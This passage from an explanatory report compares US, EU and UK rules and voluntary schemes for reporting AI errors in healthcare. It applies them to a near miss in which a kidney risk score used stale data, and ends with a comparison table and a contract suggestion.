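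The exclusion does not apply to software that analyses medical images or signals. Software that misses a cancer on a scan is therefore a device, while a risk score that runs before a blood result arrives may not be. If so, US device reports will contain fewer timing failures than errors of interpretation, whatever the true numbers are.

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. An incident counts as serious only if it results in harm, such as a death or serious damage to health, so a near miss does not qualify. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, which includes emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duty to report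 incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it starts on the same dates.

For medical devices, the AI Act leaves the reporting of harm to health mostly to the EU's existing device rules. Those rules cover incidents that might have led to death or serious deterioration in health, so a maker may have to report some near misses. The incident must still involve a fault in the device or in the maker's instructions. If the hospital's data feed was late and the software worked as described, the maker would probably conclude that it did not have to report the incident.

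Manufacturers must report serious incidents with medical devices to the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, including some that might have caused serious harm but didn't. Hospital staff can report voluntarily through the agency's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports about software and about events that nearly caused an injury. The scheme is the simplest official route for a case like the woman's, provided the score counts as a device.

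Voluntary bodies in the United States accept reports of near misses more readily. ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, has collected reports of device problems since 1972. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 26 August 2026) reports that it has extended its free, confidential network to AI errors. The network explicitly accepts errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, replies to the sender and can warn makers, hospitals and regulators. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. This uncertainty will limit any scheme that depends on staff noticing errors.

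In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance (CHAI, 2025). According to another National Law Review article, it encourages hospitals to report AI near misses, without patients' names, through patient safety organisations or the Joint Commission's own process for serious events. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists making sure that AI tools rely on current data among the recommended monitoring tasks. This task relates more closely to timing failures than anything in the other schemes, but the guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification described in 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

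| Rule or body | Who reports | Would the kidney-score near miss count? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Makers and hospitals | Probably not, and not at all if the score is excluded software |
| EU AI Act | Makers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, because nobody came to serious harm |
| EU device rules | Makers | Only if the software or its instructions were at fault |
| UK regulator | Makers, and staff voluntarily | Staff could report it if the score is a device |
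| ECRI | Hospitals and staff, voluntarily | Yes |
| Joint Commission guidance | Hospitals, voluntarily | Yes |

No mandatory rule in the table clearly covers the case, although the same score may run at 02:00 in dozens of other hospitals. Only the vendor knows which ones. A hospital that wants the others to hear about the problem can use the purchase contract to require this. For example, the contract could oblige the vendor to tell every customer within a week when one of them finds that the software used an old value without marking it.
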